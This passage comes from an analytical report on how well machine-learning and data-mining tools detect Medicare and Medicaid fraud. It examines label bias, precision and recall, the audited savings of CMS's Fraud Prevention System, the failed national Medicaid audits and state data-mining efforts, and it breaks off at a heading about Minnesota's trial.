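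Like any enforcement record, the list omits offenders nobody has caught, so some of the 371,000 apparently false flags may be right, and there is no way to tell how many from the data. The offenders who are caught are also not a random sample. Leder-Luis and Malani argue that the choice of cases depends on prosecutors' budgets and on the financial, political or career rewards of bringing them. The most influential features in Johnson and Khoshgoftaar's model included services per day, total services and total payments. This could be because busy practices commit more fraud or because investigators prefer big cases, and a model trained on these labels can't be used to determine which. Later work from the group, described in Florida Atlantic University's *New AI Technique Significantly Boosts Medicare Fraud Detection*, relies on the same list.

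In *Medicare Home Health Fraud*, Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2026) define a Medicare home health agency as fraudulent if a federal strike force prosecuted it. They trained a model on agencies in the nine court districts where strike forces operated between 2009 and 2013, then used it to estimate how likely each agency elsewhere was to have been prosecuted if a strike force had been present. They estimate that fraudulent agencies accounted for 3.4% of Medicare home health spending in 2008, or about $520 million. These agencies tended to rely on doctors who referred extremely large numbers of patients, give unusually uniform care and serve healthier patients than average.

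The method corrects for where enforcement happened, but not for fraud the strike forces missed. Estimating total fraud is also easier than identifying suspects. A model that correctly gives each of 100 agencies a 10% chance of fraud gets the total of ten right but cannot identify which ten.

### Ranking hospitals without labels

Shekhar, Leder-Luis and Akoglu (2025), in *Can Machine Learning Target Health Care Fraud?*, trained their model without labels and used enforcement records only to check the result. They analysed 7.3 million Medicare claims from 2,207 hospitals in 2017, worth $80 billion. Their model combines three kinds of evidence:

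- unusual combinations of diagnosis and procedure codes
- more expensive billing categories than those of hospitals with similar patients or services
- higher spending than patients' medical histories over the previous five years would predict

Several algorithms rank the hospitals on this evidence, and a voting procedure merges the rankings into one list.

To test the list, the researchers searched thousands of Justice Department press releases about Medicare for the hospitals' names. The department had named about one hospital in 12. Among the 50 most suspicious hospitals on the list, it had named 21 (42%), or 4.9 times the overall rate. This ratio, called the lift, averaged about 2 over the whole ranking.

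An earlier version, *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Explainable Health Care Fraud Detection* (2022), reported a lift of 8 and found 21 named hospitals in the top 50. The lift is smaller in the final version because the comparison group changed. The earlier version covered 7,661 providers, of which the department had named only one in 20, while the final version covers only acute care hospitals.

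Rarity also explains why this model appears much more precise than the ones trained on the exclusion list. The Florida Atlantic model improved on chance about 20-fold, yet its precision for doctors' services was still below 1%. This model improved on chance only fivefold but reached 42% precision because so many hospitals had been named. The top 50 included only about 11% of the named hospitals, so recall at that cutoff was low.

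Shekhar and colleagues regard 42% as a lower bound, since the other 29 hospitals may have committed fraud that nobody prosecuted. That is a fair point, but the figure could also be too high, because a hospital counts as a hit if the department ever named it, in any year and for any conduct, and a hospital chain's name can be enough for a match. In the 2022 version, the top-ranked hospital had two settlements, but the reasons for them did not directly match the billing patterns the model flagged.

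Hospital size may matter as well. The suspicious hospitals were nearly all urban and served more patients than average, and a hospital with more patients has more chances to face a lawsuit. The researchers compared their list with rankings by average payment, which beat chance by a smaller margin than the list did. They did not compare it with a ranking by number of patients.

The researchers tested whether sicker patients could explain the result, since such patients may seek out more sophisticated hospitals. Emergency patients are less likely to have chosen their hospital, and on emergency claims alone the lift in the top 50 fell to 1.4. The drop may partly reflect the more limited emergency data and partly differences between patients.

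The test is stronger because its labels came mostly from sources other than data analysis. Of the 449 press releases that mention the hospitals, 55% contain the word "whistleblower" and only 3% contain the word "data". The model therefore flagged the same hospitals as the department based on largely separate evidence. The research also has a route into policy because Leder-Luis is now deputy executive director of the White House Task Force to Eliminate Fraud, according to the slides for the talk *Fighting Health Care Fraud* (2026).

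### The Medicaid dental study

*Outlier detection in healthcare fraud* (van Capelleveen, Poel and colleagues, 2016) provides the closest thing to a measured precision for Medicaid. The researchers ran outlier detection on about 650,000 dental claims from one state's Medicaid programme and asked two fraud experts to review the 17 most suspicious of 369 dentists. The experts would have referred 12 of them (71%) for further investigation. The other five had special characteristics that explained their billing.

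Thornton, van Capelleveen and colleagues describe the steps in an earlier account of the same work, *Outlier-based Health Insurance Fraud Detection for U.S. Medicaid Data*. The claims covered 11 months in 2012 and 2013. The team excluded specialists and dentists with little Medicaid business, then compared the rest on 14 measures, such as payment per patient and sudden jumps in weekly claims. Dentists received one flag for each measure on which they were outliers. Thirty-five dentists had at least two flags, and 17 of them had at least three.

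Requiring three flags removes most of the false alarms that arise by chance. If each of the 14 measures independently flagged 1% of honest dentists, an honest dentist would have a 13% chance (1 − 0.99^14) of getting at least one flag, which would be about 48 of the 369. The chance of three or more would be about 0.03%, so the team would expect no such dentists. But the measures aren't independent. A dentist with an unusual practice may stand out on several of them for the same innocent reason, which is probably how five dentists whose flags could be explained reached the top 17.

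One dentist billed nearly a fifth of all procedures, about 140, to the same tooth number; the next most common tooth appeared 27 times. Another went from around 100 claims a week to almost 300, and many of the children seen that week received identical treatments on different teeth. A third suddenly went from no claims to claims for more than 300 patients a week, but this may have been a mobile dental practice.

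The 71% figure is based on only 17 dentists, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 87%. The experts could see the flags when they judged the cases, which may have influenced them. Nobody reviewed the dentists without flags, so recall is unknown. A referral also does not prove fraud. Thornton and colleagues reasonably argue that convictions take too long to be a practical measure of success, but most of insurers' referrals to Medicaid Fraud Control Units do not lead to a case.

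The setting was also favourable because general dentists do similar work, so peer comparison suits them better than it suits home care agencies. Thornton and colleagues put earlier success rates for this kind of targeting at roughly 10%, so 71% may be near the top of what outlier detection can achieve.

### Measuring precision in live use

None of these studies measures the precision of a Medicaid tool in daily use, meaning the share of its flags that are confirmed as correct. The dental study was a single test on past claims, and the other figures concern Medicare and depend on enforcement records. A tool's flag rate, the share of claims it marks for review, is easier to measure but does not show how many flags were correct.

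A state could measure both precision and recall by reviewing two random samples of claims, one with flags and one without. Suppose its software flags 2,000 of 100,000 claims:

1. Reviewers read the records behind 400 of the flagged claims and find 100 improper. Precision is 25%, which implies about 500 improper claims among the 2,000.
2. They read the records behind 1,000 of the unflagged claims and find 20 improper. That is 2%, or about 1,960 of the remaining 98,000.
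3. Recall is 500 ÷ (500 + 1,960), or about 20%.

The reviewers should not know which claims the software had flagged. Without the second sample, the state would not discover that its software misses four-fifths of the improper claims.

The PERM audit already supplies nearly 27,000 randomly chosen fee-for-service claims that people have checked. Running a tool on those claims and comparing its flags with the auditors' findings would give a rough estimate of the tool's precision at little cost. If the tool flagged 1% of claims, the estimate would rest on about 270 flags. It would also apply to improper payments, not fraud.

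## What has predictive analytics saved in Medicare?

CMS's Fraud Prevention System (FPS), which covers Medicare fee-for-service claims, is the best-audited tool of this kind. Congress required the health department's inspector general to check its savings for the first three years. The inspector general estimated savings far below the figures CMS preferred, but still above the system's cost. More recent savings figures are much larger, but auditors have tested them less.

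### The 2010 law and the first year

The Small Business Jobs Act of 2010 gave CMS $100 million for a system to analyse Medicare claims before payment and stop improper ones. The law let CMS start with the ten states with the most fraud and expand to the rest of the country by 2014, but CMS launched the Fraud Prevention System (FPS) nationwide at once. For each of the first three years, HHS had to report the system's savings, and its Office of Inspector General (OIG) had to certify the figures.

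GAO's *Medicare Fraud Prevention* (2012) found that CMS had not defined the financial benefits it expected from FPS or decided how to measure them. CMS also had not connected FPS to the payment system, so the software could not hold suspect claims for review. CMS later fixed both problems, and GAO closed its recommendations as implemented.

CMS's *Report to Congress Fraud Prevention System First Implementation Year* (2012) claimed savings of $115.4 million against costs of $34.7 million, or $3.30 for every dollar spent. More than half of the savings, $68.2 million, was the estimated value of unresolved cases referred to law enforcement, according to a breakdown in CMS's *Fraud Prevention System Return on Investment Fourth Implementation Year*. CMS had denied or suspended $17.8 million in payments, about half the cost of the system. HHS OIG's *The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Could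 Improve Its Processes* (2019) later reported that the inspector general's auditors could not determine whether the savings were accurate.

### Identified and adjusted savings

CMS responded by working out adjustment factors, which estimate how much of each type of saving it will actually collect or avoid paying. For example, if a contractor finds that Medicare overpaid a provider by $1 million, the identified saving is $1 million. If Medicare usually collects 15% of such debts, the adjusted saving is $150,000.

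HHS OIG's *The Fraud Prevention System Identified Millions in Medicare Savings* certified both kinds of savings figure for the second year, and the auditors certified both again for the third year. The law did not require certification after that.

| Period | Identified savings | Adjusted savings | Cost | Identified return per dollar | Adjusted return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2011 to June 2012 | $115.4 million (not verified) | None calculated | $34.7 million | $3.30 | None calculated |
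| October 2012 to September 2013 | $210.7 million | $54.2 million | About $40 million | $5.20 | $1.34 |
| 2014 | $454.0 million | $133.2 million | $46.9 million | $9.70 | $2.84 |
| 2015 | $654.8 million (not certified) | None published | $57.1 million | $11.50 | None published |

CMS spent another $21.9 million in the gaps between the first three reporting periods, which the returns leave out.

### What the third-year audit removed

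CMS's contractors reported $586 million in savings from the Fraud Prevention System (FPS) in its third year. HHS OIG's *The Fraud Prevention System Increased Recovery and Prevention of Improper Medicare Payments* (2015) reduced that figure twice, first by excluding about $132 million in savings from actions to which FPS had contributed nothing. In one case, a contractor had found a suspect provider through its own data analysis and begun to act before an analyst noticed that FPS had also flagged the provider. The analyst added the flag to the file, and the contractor credited all $981,000 in savings to FPS.

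The adjustment factors then reduced the remaining $454.0 million to $133.2 million.

| Action against the provider | Identified savings | Share kept | Adjusted savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking the right to bill Medicare | $135.6 million | 55% | $75.2 million |
| Overpayments sent for collection | $134.8 million | 15% | $20.8 million |
| Prepayment edits (claims held for review) | $24.0 million | 59% | $14.2 million |
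| Payment suspensions | $9.8 million | 96% | $9.5 million |
| Referrals to law enforcement | $142.3 million | 6% | $8.4 million |
| Claims rejected automatically by FPS edits | $6.0 million | 67% | $4.0 million |
| Automatic denials for particular providers | $1.5 million | 78% | $1.1 million |

More than three quarters of the reduction came from overpayments and law enforcement referrals, where Medicare had already paid and had to recover the money. Savings from payments it had not yet made fell much less.

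Even in the adjusted figure, 56% of the savings come from revocations, valued at an estimate of what Medicare would have paid those providers had they stayed in the programme. Without revocations, the return falls from $2.84 to $1.24 per dollar spent. CMS actually stopped $28.8 million in payments through edits and suspensions, less than the $46.9 million cost.

The auditors also gave FPS full credit for cases in which other sources had helped. In one investigation, FPS added two suspect providers to those that investigators already knew about, and it got credit for all $16 million in identified savings. About $47.4 million of the adjusted savings came from existing investigations to which FPS had contributed. Without those savings, the return is $1.83.

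A harder problem is that the certified figures do not measure how much more FPS saved than investigators would have saved without it. They might, for example, have saved money by following more tips from patients. The law required the department to compare FPS with other methods, but the department made no comparison for the third year because, it said, similar programmes were hard to identify.

### Debts that Medicare could not collect

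HHS OIG's 2019 review found that contractors had identified $385.9 million in overpayments and law enforcement referrals over the second and third years, of which CMS could expect to recover only $39.2 million, about 10%.

Some providers had closed, run out of money or disappeared by the time Medicare sent a demand. Contractors often made this worse by taking too long to pass cases to the firms that collect the debts. One provider owed $1.8 million but stopped receiving Medicare payments the month after its case was sent for collection, and the collectors recovered nothing. Another successfully appealed $3.8 million of a $5.5 million demand. CMS had counted both demands in full as identified savings.

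Savings estimates for referrals to law enforcement were even less reliable because contractors had no standard way to value them. One contractor estimated about $630,000 in identified savings by multiplying a provider's $970,000 in payments over three years by 65%, the share of claims it had rejected in an earlier, limited review. Law enforcement declined the case, and when the contractor calculated the overpayments properly, they came to about $4,000.

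### Why CMS kept publishing the larger figure

CMS told the auditors in 2015 that it would keep basing decisions about expanding FPS mainly on identified savings. It argued that FPS is meant to find suspicious providers, while recovering money depends on many other processes. It also pointed to benefits that are hard to value in dollars, such as deterring fraud and improving cooperation with law enforcement.

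This argument has some merit, because the software hasn't failed if FPS correctly identifies a fraudulent supplier and a slow collector doesn't recover the money. But return on investment is supposed to measure what the government gets for its money, and it gets nothing from a debt it doesn't collect. HHS OIG replied that adjusted savings should guide decisions about expansion, which seems right for that purpose.

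The 2015 return is much lower when calculated from adjusted rather than identified savings. CMS reported a return of $11.50 per dollar, but 65% of the identified savings were overpayments and law enforcement referrals. Applying the 2014 share for each type of action to the 2015 amounts gives adjusted savings of just under $200 million, or about $3.50 per dollar. This estimate is rough because collection rates vary between contractors and from year to year. It still suggests that FPS was improving, but by much less than the published return implied.

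### Which models produced the savings?

FPS contained 89 models at the end of 2015. HHS OIG's *The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Could Improve Performance Measures* (2017) found that CMS did not know how much each model had saved, because the system had no function for tracing savings back to the model that had started an investigation. CMS instead judged each model by the share of its leads that contractors considered suspicious enough to investigate. A model could do well on that measure even if few of its leads resulted in action.

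The savings cannot be credited to machine learning. Only nine of the 89 models were predictive models based on known fraud cases. Most of the others flagged unusual billing or applied written rules, and any of them could have produced the largest savings.

CMS launched FPS 2.0 in March 2017, designing it to connect each action with the model behind the lead. It also promised to use adjusted as well as identified savings when evaluating models internally. In 2016, it had given contractors clearer instructions about when to credit FPS, and it reported that the number of wrongly credited savings then fell dramatically.

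### How often did leads end in action?

GAO's 2017 review is one of the few sources on how FPS leads performed in daily use. In fiscal 2015, 44% of the investigations that FPS started led to administrative action against the provider, just above CMS's target of 42%. The following year, the share fell to 38%, below the target of 45%.

These percentages do not measure the precision of the flags. Contractors had already discarded leads that did not look suspicious, so the share of all leads that ended in action must have been lower. But an investigation may have ended without action because the contractor could not gather enough evidence against a fraudulent provider.

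In fiscal 2016, 22% of the contractors' new investigations began with FPS, and nearly half began with tips and other referrals. FPS also contributed to many cases that began elsewhere. It was associated with 47% of the overpayments sent for collection that year but only 29% of the estimated savings from them, because the overpayments associated with FPS tended to be smaller than average.

Contractors told GAO that FPS helped them find and sort suspects faster, but that the investigations themselves generally took as long as any others because someone still had to visit the provider or read medical records. CMS had no data to check either claim.

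FPS also saves money through its edits, which are ordinary rules rather than predictive models. The edits denied $33.6 million in claims in fiscal 2016, and CMS counted $20.4 million of that as savings after allowing for claims that providers resubmitted. For fiscal 2024, CMS reported that the edits had prevented $207 million in improper payments, according to GAO's March 2026 report.

### The $11.9 billion estimate

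That 2026 report contains much larger figures. CMS estimates that its contractors' fraud cases prevented $11.9 billion in potentially fraudulent Medicare payments from fiscal 2022 through 2024. It links $2.06 billion of this, or 17%, to the Fraud Prevention System (FPS).

| Action | All fraud cases | Linked to FPS | What the figure represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocations and deactivations | $7,962 million | $505 million | Estimated cost avoidance |
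| Payment suspensions | $2,579 million | $1,073 million | Estimated cost avoidance |
| Overpayment recoveries | $652 million | $304 million | Excess payments collected |
| Law enforcement referrals | $554 million | $176 million | Estimate of what courts may order |
| Automated prepayment denials | $132 million | Not tracked | Claims denied |
| Prepayment claim reviews | $27 million | Not tracked | Claims denied |
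| Total | $11,906 million | $2,057 million | |

Nearly 89% of the total savings is cost avoidance from revocations, deactivations and suspensions, and less than 6% is recovered overpayments. For cases linked to the Fraud Prevention System (FPS), cost avoidance from these actions makes up 77% and recovered overpayments 15%.

The total also grew unevenly, from $1.06 billion in 2022 to $2.31 billion in 2023 and $8.53 billion in 2024. Revocations that CMS did not link to FPS account for about $7 billion of the 2024 figure, and CMS officials said that most of this came from the urinary catheter scheme. Savings linked to FPS fell that year, from $908 million to $786 million. Excluding the $7 billion, FPS was linked to 42% of the savings, close to the roughly 40% of contractors' cases that involved the system.

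CMS counts a case as linked to FPS if information from FPS went into developing the lead, even if it made no material difference to the investigation or the resulting action. CMS does not track the main source of each lead because many leads have several sources. In the third-year audit, by contrast, HHS OIG looked for evidence that FPS had contributed to the action, and it rejected nearly a quarter of the reported savings. A similar check might also reduce the $2.06 billion.

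The linked figure may also be too low. It includes no prepayment denials, because CMS does not record which ones involve FPS, although all prepayment denials together came to only $159 million. It also excludes savings from FPS's own edits, because it covers only contractors' fraud cases.

GAO compared CMS's data with published reports and interviewed officials. It found the data reliable enough to describe CMS's estimates, but did not independently corroborate them. The $2.06 billion averages $686 million a year, about five times the adjusted savings for 2014, but the two figures are based on different tests of what FPS contributed. GAO does not report what FPS cost to run in these years, so the $2.84 return can't be updated from its figures.

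### The catheter case

The catheter scheme is the best argument for fast detection. According to the Justice Department, the alleged fraudsters bought existing medical supply companies that could already bill Medicare. CMS suspended payments to the 15 suppliers and says this blocked over 99% of the $4 billion they billed. It later revoked their enrolment.

CMS divided the savings from this one scheme between payment suspensions and revocations, and it says its method avoids counting them twice. The estimate is firmer than many because the suppliers had already submitted the claims that CMS suspended, whereas for a typical revocation CMS has to guess what the provider would have billed.

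Software's contribution is less clear. Software may have been involved even without a link to FPS, since the UPICs also run their own models. But many private insurers also identified suppliers in the scheme on their own, and billing on this scale would have been hard to miss for long. Analytics could have helped by detecting the scheme sooner. Even if the suppliers had spread their $4 billion evenly over two years, they would have submitted about $170 million in claims each month. Stopping such a scheme one month sooner could pay for several years of FPS at its 2014 cost.

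Good detection still left some payers unprotected. When Medicare suspends a supplier, it still fully processes the claims and withholds only its own payment, so the claims looked approved to the insurers and state Medicaid agencies that cover patients' share of the bill. CMS generally did not tell these payers about suspensions. Private insurers estimated that they may have paid the 15 suppliers tens of millions of dollars, while the known Medicaid loss was small. CMS began sending lists of suspended providers to these payers in December 2025 and plans to do so monthly.

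### The Fraud Defense Operations Center

CMS set up the Fraud Defense Operations Center in 2025 to act faster on cases like this. According to GAO, its staff and law enforcement officials review unusual billing together and decide more quickly whether to suspend a provider or take other action. The savings claimed for the centre exceed $2 billion, but GAO gives no savings figure for it, and the $11.9 billion estimate covers only the years before it opened.

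The $2 billion figure could be fairly reliable or very uncertain, depending on what it includes. Suspended payments are the most reliable of the three main categories, since CMS expected to keep 96% of the money in the 2014 FPS cases. But suspensions are temporary, and when one ends, CMS uses the withheld money to cover what the provider owes and pays the provider the rest. Estimates of future billing by revoked providers are less reliable, and demands for past overpayments are the least reliable. At the 2014 adjustment rates, the $2 billion would become $1.9 billion if it were all suspensions, $1.1 billion if it were all revocations and about $300 million if it were all overpayments sent for collection.

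Little of this could be credited to AI with confidence. The centre's main change is to put the people who can authorise action in the same room, which could save money even if the models stayed the same. Separating that effect from the models' effect would require comparing, for example, similar leads that did and did not go through the centre. Any estimate of the return per dollar would also need to include the cost of investigators' and law enforcement officials' time. In 2014, investigating contractors accounted for $21.6 million of FPS's $46.9 million cost.

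### Why CMS did not extend FPS to Medicaid

The 2010 law also required the department to study whether to extend predictive analytics to Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program. The department considered all 50 states and Puerto Rico and concluded that a systematic expansion to every state was not cost-effective or feasible "at this time", as HHS OIG reported with the third-year audit in 2015.

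The full audit lists the department's reasons: differences in state policy, programme structure, the readiness of state computer systems, staffing, data availability and cost. States cover different amounts of care, so each model would need to be adapted and tested for every state. Each state would also need investigators to follow up the leads.

FPS's system contractors cost $23 million in 2014. If adapting and running the software cost only a tenth as much in each state, 50 states would spend $115 million a year, not counting the cost of investigating leads. Large states might still recover their costs, but small ones would have fewer improper payments to recover them from.

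The department's conclusion was therefore about a single expansion to all states. The department did not find that predictive models fail on Medicaid claims, and CMS said it could still help states use techniques it had learned from FPS.

CMS has since moved closer to a shared approach through the UPICs and the Medicaid team it set up in 2026, though this is not the same as running FPS on every state's claims before payment. Some of the obstacles from 2015 remain, as CMS's misreading of New York's personal care codes showed.

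## What did earlier data mining of Medicaid claims recover?

Medicaid had a national data-mining programme before Medicare's Fraud Prevention System existed. CMS paid the programme's contractors $102 million over about five years, and their audits identified less than $20 million in potential overpayments. State fraud units now search claims data themselves, but the national figures do not show how much those searches have recovered.

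### The National Medicaid Audit Program

States were mainly responsible for checking Medicaid claims until 2005, when Congress directed CMS to hire contractors to audit claims too. CMS began in 2007 with test audits of 27 providers in four states and the District of Columbia. The states proposed the targets from their own claims records. Before those audits had finished, CMS started a much larger round, choosing the targets from a national file, according to GAO's *National Medicaid Audit Program* (2012).

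For each search, CMS specified a state, a type of claim, a range of dates and one of about 100 algorithms, each a set of fixed rules. One algorithm, for example, flagged services dated after the patient's death, and another flagged home care billed while the patient was in hospital. A review contractor ran the search, usually within 60 days, and returned a list of providers ranked by how much Medicaid might have overpaid them. CMS staff chose which providers to audit from these lists, and a second contractor audited them by reading patient records and sometimes visiting. If the audit found an overpayment, the state had to collect it.

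The searches flagged far more providers than anyone could audit. HHS OIG found that searches assigned in the first half of 2010 flagged 113,378 providers, from which CMS chose 244 audit targets. ACDIS, a trade association for hospital documentation specialists, reported in *Review Medicaid Integrity Contractors identify $282 million in potential overpayments* (2012) that potential overpayments totaled $282 million for the full list and $39.8 million for the 244 targets. That averages about $2,500 per provider on the full list and about $163,000 per target. CMS generally considered $2,000 or less too little to be worth collecting.

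The audits found much less than that. By February 2012, CMS had assigned 1,550 audits based on the national file:

| Status | Audits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final report with an overpayment | 59 | 4% |
| Draft report | 296 | 19% |
| Under way | 118 | 8% |
| Discontinued | 625 | 40% |
| Little or no overpayment found | 415 | 27% |
| On hold | 37 | 2% |

The 4% figure understates a little how often the audits found overpayments, because many of the drafts would have become final reports. If all the drafts had held up, about a quarter of the audits no longer under way would have found an overpayment. But the amounts were small, with the 59 finished audits identifying $7.4 million in total and half of them finding $16,000 or less. Delaware and the District of Columbia accounted for all but about $1 million of the total.

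HHS OIG also examined 370 audits that CMS assigned in the first half of 2010, and judged that 81% had found no overpayment or were unlikely to. Only 11% were complete and had found overpayments, which totalled $6.9 million (Carroll, 2012). Seven audits planned jointly with states accounted for $6.2 million of that. The other 34 or so therefore found an average of about $20,000 each.

### What the programme cost

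Across all types of audit, contractors identified about 20 cents in potential overpayments for every dollar CMS paid them. This figure overstates the programme's return because it leaves out the salaries of CMS staff and the time state employees spent helping. It also counts the amounts sent to states for collection, which may be much more than the states collected.

If every draft had been confirmed at the average amount for finished audits of its type, the total would have risen to about $70 million, still well below the cost. Audits still under way could have added more, but at further expense.

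CMS told Congress that contractors had identified $10.7 million by September 2010, but it didn't separate the types of audit, which hid how badly the audits based on the national file were doing. GAO calculated that $8.4 million of the total came from the test audits and only $2.4 million from the national file.

### What was wrong with the data

The national file consisted of quarterly claims extracts that states sent CMS for research. The extracts omitted details that auditors need, including provider names and service descriptions. They also missed later corrections, so a claim that a provider had already corrected could still look like an overpayment. In 2009 HHS OIG found that the data were more than a year old on average.

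In one state, CMS assigned 81 audits of providers who appeared to bill more than 24 hours of care in a day. The providers turned out to be large practices whose staff could legitimately work more than 24 hours combined, and CMS discontinued all 81 audits. The rule was sensible, but applying it correctly required knowing who had given the care, which the file did not show.

Health Data Management's *Review of Medicaid Audit Program Finds Big Flaws* describes similar errors, including outpatient claims mislabeled as inpatient in the data. In 13 other audits, the supposed overpayments had already been corrected.

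Better data would not have prevented every mistake. Contractors decided that Medicaid had overpaid certain community health centres because they assumed a follow-up visit should cost less than a first visit, but Medicaid pays those centres the same rate for both. State agency staff could have explained this before the audit began.

State officials warned CMS about the national file's limits when the programme started, and HHS OIG published its criticism in August 2009, yet CMS assigned 78% of the audits after that date. CMS officials told GAO that the file was readily available, while collecting and standardising each state's full records would have been a lot of work for everyone. That was a real difficulty, but 13 of the 16 states GAO contacted volunteered to share their records.

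### What changed when states helped to plan the audits

In 2010 CMS began joint audits, which mostly used the states' own claims records. State officials helped choose the targets. The joint audits resembled the original test audits, and both did much better than the audits based on the national file.

| Type of audit | Main source of data | Final reports with findings | Potential overpayments | Median finding |
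|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | State claims records | 26 | About $8.1 million | About $140,000 |
| National file | Extracts held by CMS | 59 | $7.4 million | $16,000 |
| Joint | Mostly state claims records | 6 | $4.4 million | About $600,000 |

The test audits cost about $4.3 million and identified nearly $2 for every dollar spent, compared with about 12 cents for the rest of the programme.

It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from better data and how much from local knowledge, since CMS changed both at once. The comparison also favours the smaller efforts, because a state asked to name a few targets will presumably start with its strongest suspects, and the yield should fall as it works down the list.

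Still, the joint audits identified $36 million in overpayments in fiscal 2015, up from $2 million in fiscal 2012, according to *GAO Encourages More CMS Collaboration with States on Medicaid Program Integrity Efforts*, Mondaq's summary of a later GAO review. That is a large improvement on the earlier audits, but tiny compared with total Medicaid spending, which was expected to reach $576 billion in 2016.

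Joint audits also took state employees' time. One state spent a week training the contractor's staff in its policies, and another said reviewing the contractor's audits had created a bottleneck in its own work. Most of the states GAO interviewed still thought the effort was worthwhile and wanted more of these audits.

### Texas and 21CT

Texas's health commission bought more ambitious software from 21CT, an Austin company that had worked on military intelligence, under a contract worth about $20 million. The software was supposed to combine claims with other records and map the links between providers and patients, so that investigators could find organised fraud much faster. In December 2014 the state cancelled a planned extension worth about $90 million, after the press reported that 21CT had won the work without ordinary competitive bidding.

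Earlier that year, staff of the Sunset Advisory Commission, which reviews Texas agencies for the legislature, had criticised the state office that used 21CT's software because it collected very little of the overpayments it identified. They mainly faulted how the office chose and managed its investigations. The gap between identified and collected money covers all of the office's work, so it does not show how accurate the software was. It does suggest that the state was buying more leads for an office that already struggled to recover money from the ones it had.

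### Data mining by state fraud units

Federal rules long barred Medicaid Fraud Control Units (MFCUs) from using federal money to search claims data for suspects. The units were supposed to work from referrals, while the state Medicaid agency searched the data. HHS OIG lifted the ban in *State Medicaid Fraud Control Units; Data Mining* (2013), on the condition that units report the costs and results of their searches.

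Florida had started data mining earlier, in October 2010, under a federal waiver. Florida State University's *FINAL MEDS AD Waiver Evaluation* (2013) reports that three analysts worked on it part-time, adding up to less than one full-time job. They looked for spikes and other unusual billing with standard tools such as Excel and did not write their own algorithms. The state Medicaid agency checked each proposed project for overlap with existing work, and it turned down 11 of 71 proposals.

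By mid-2013 data mining had produced 52 complaints, of which 28 became cases, or 4.4% of the unit's new cases over the period. Complaints from data mining were more likely to become cases than those from other sources. Just over half did so, compared with about 22% of all complaints. But the cases did not go far:

- Twelve of the 28 had closed, none with a conviction, plea agreement or settlement.
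- Seven of those 12 closed for lack of evidence. Among all the cases the unit closed in the same two years, the share was about 11%.

This may reflect the age of the cases more than data mining itself. Weak cases tend to close first, and the other 16 were still open after less than three years, which is not long for a fraud prosecution. The experiment cost only about $105,000, so one modest recovery could have paid for it. Florida State University also found that analysts could answer investigators' questions faster and add information to cases that had begun elsewhere, benefits that the case counts don't include.

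Many more units now do this work. By January 2026, HHS OIG's *Data Mining Applications* listed 26 of the 53 units as approved. In August, HHS OIG stopped requiring approval, as Maxwell (2026) announced in *Permissible Data Mining Activities*. Units that use federal money for data mining must still report each year how much they spent, how many cases they opened and how much they recovered or expect to recover.

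Those reports would show what data mining has gained, but HHS OIG's *Medicaid Fraud Control Units Annual Report* (2026) does not break down convictions or recoveries by how each case began. Its fiscal 2025 totals therefore cannot show whether data mining does better or worse than referrals.

The longer trend shows no sign of a large effect. MFCUs nationwide obtained 1,564 convictions in fiscal 2016, by the end of which only eight of the 26 units had approval for data mining, and 1,185 in fiscal 2025. Many other things affected convictions in between, including the pandemic, so the fall is not evidence that data mining failed, but any gain was too small to stand out.

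Some of the largest recoveries came from sources other than data mining. Besides the McKinsey case, the biggest example in the annual report is a $135 million settlement with an Indiana hospital network. A whistleblower had alleged that the network paid doctors to refer patients to its own facilities, and each of the resulting claims could have looked normal.

### Referrals from managed care insurers

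In 2021 HHS OIG began a campaign to get insurers, which run their own analytics, to send more fraud referrals to MFCUs. By fiscal 2025 the number of these referrals had doubled, but the number of cases MFCUs opened from them had grown by less than 50%.

| Fiscal year | Fraud referrals from insurers | Cases opened | Cases per 100 referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,971 | 774 | 26 |
| 2022 | 3,196 | 816 | 26 |
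| 2023 | 4,068 | 893 | 22 |
| 2024 | 4,650 | 1,078 | 23 |
| 2025 | 5,991 | 1,134 | 19 |

Units received 3,020 more referrals in 2025 than in 2021 and opened 360 more cases, or about 12 for every 100 extra referrals. This ratio is approximate because some cases may come from the previous year's referrals. HHS OIG also does not record how many referrals began with software, so the table can't be used to test insurers' models.

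Part of the problem is the quality of referrals. In Florida, insurers sent 1,000 of the 1,862 fraud referrals that the MFCU received in fiscal 2022 to 2024, according to HHS OIG's *Florida Medicaid Fraud Control Unit* (2026). The unit's managers called many of the insurers' referrals poor. They largely blamed a rule that gives insurers five days to report a suspicion, which leaves little time to gather documents. Staff then had to ask the insurers for more information. The unit is working with the state on a standard form, and HHS OIG suggested that it could also ask the state to reconsider the deadline.

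Capacity probably matters too. Nationwide spending on Medicaid Fraud Control Units (MFCUs) rose about 7% between fiscal 2024 and 2025, while insurers' referrals rose 29%. In Florida's unit, an average of 14% of posts were vacant over the three years. Texas's unit received 2,201 referrals from all sources in fiscal 2025 and opened 245 cases, according to the state's *Joint Annual Interagency Coordination Report*. That ratio of cases to referrals, about 11%, is lower than the national rate for insurers' referrals alone, though the two figures cover different mixes of complaints.

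If a referral does not become a criminal or civil case, the state agency or the insurer may still demand the money back.

### Weak data, too few investigators or weak models?

Weak data best explain the failure of the national audits. Several states told GAO that CMS's contractors ran algorithms that were identical to the states' own or less sophisticated. The contractors often could not check a lead against current records and state policies, as the states could. A machine-learning model would have had the same trouble with the 81 large practices, because no method can recover a treating provider's identity from a file that omits it.

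A shortage of investigators fits the later evidence better. The national programme had enough money for 1,550 audits, but Florida's data mining had less than one full-time analyst, and referrals from insurers are now growing much faster than the units' budgets. The two problems also make each other worse. In the national programme, state employees had to rerun searches and explain in detail why suspect claims were proper, which took some of them away from their regular duties.

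There is much less evidence about the models. Florida's high share of cases closed for lack of evidence could mean the analysts chose the wrong suspects, or that investigators could not prove well-founded suspicions. Nobody in these programmes tested a better model against a simpler one on the same claims, with the same people checking the flags. Their results are therefore a poor guide to what newer software could do with good data and enough staff.

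## What have the recent AI trials in Minnesota and Indiana found?

Since late 2025, Minnesota and Indiana have tried newer software on their Medicaid claims, Minnesota with the contractor Optum and Indiana with the technology company Oracle. Both trials flagged large sums in suspicious payments. Neither state has published how much of that money reviewers confirmed as improper or how much it recovered.

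### Why Minnesota hired Optum

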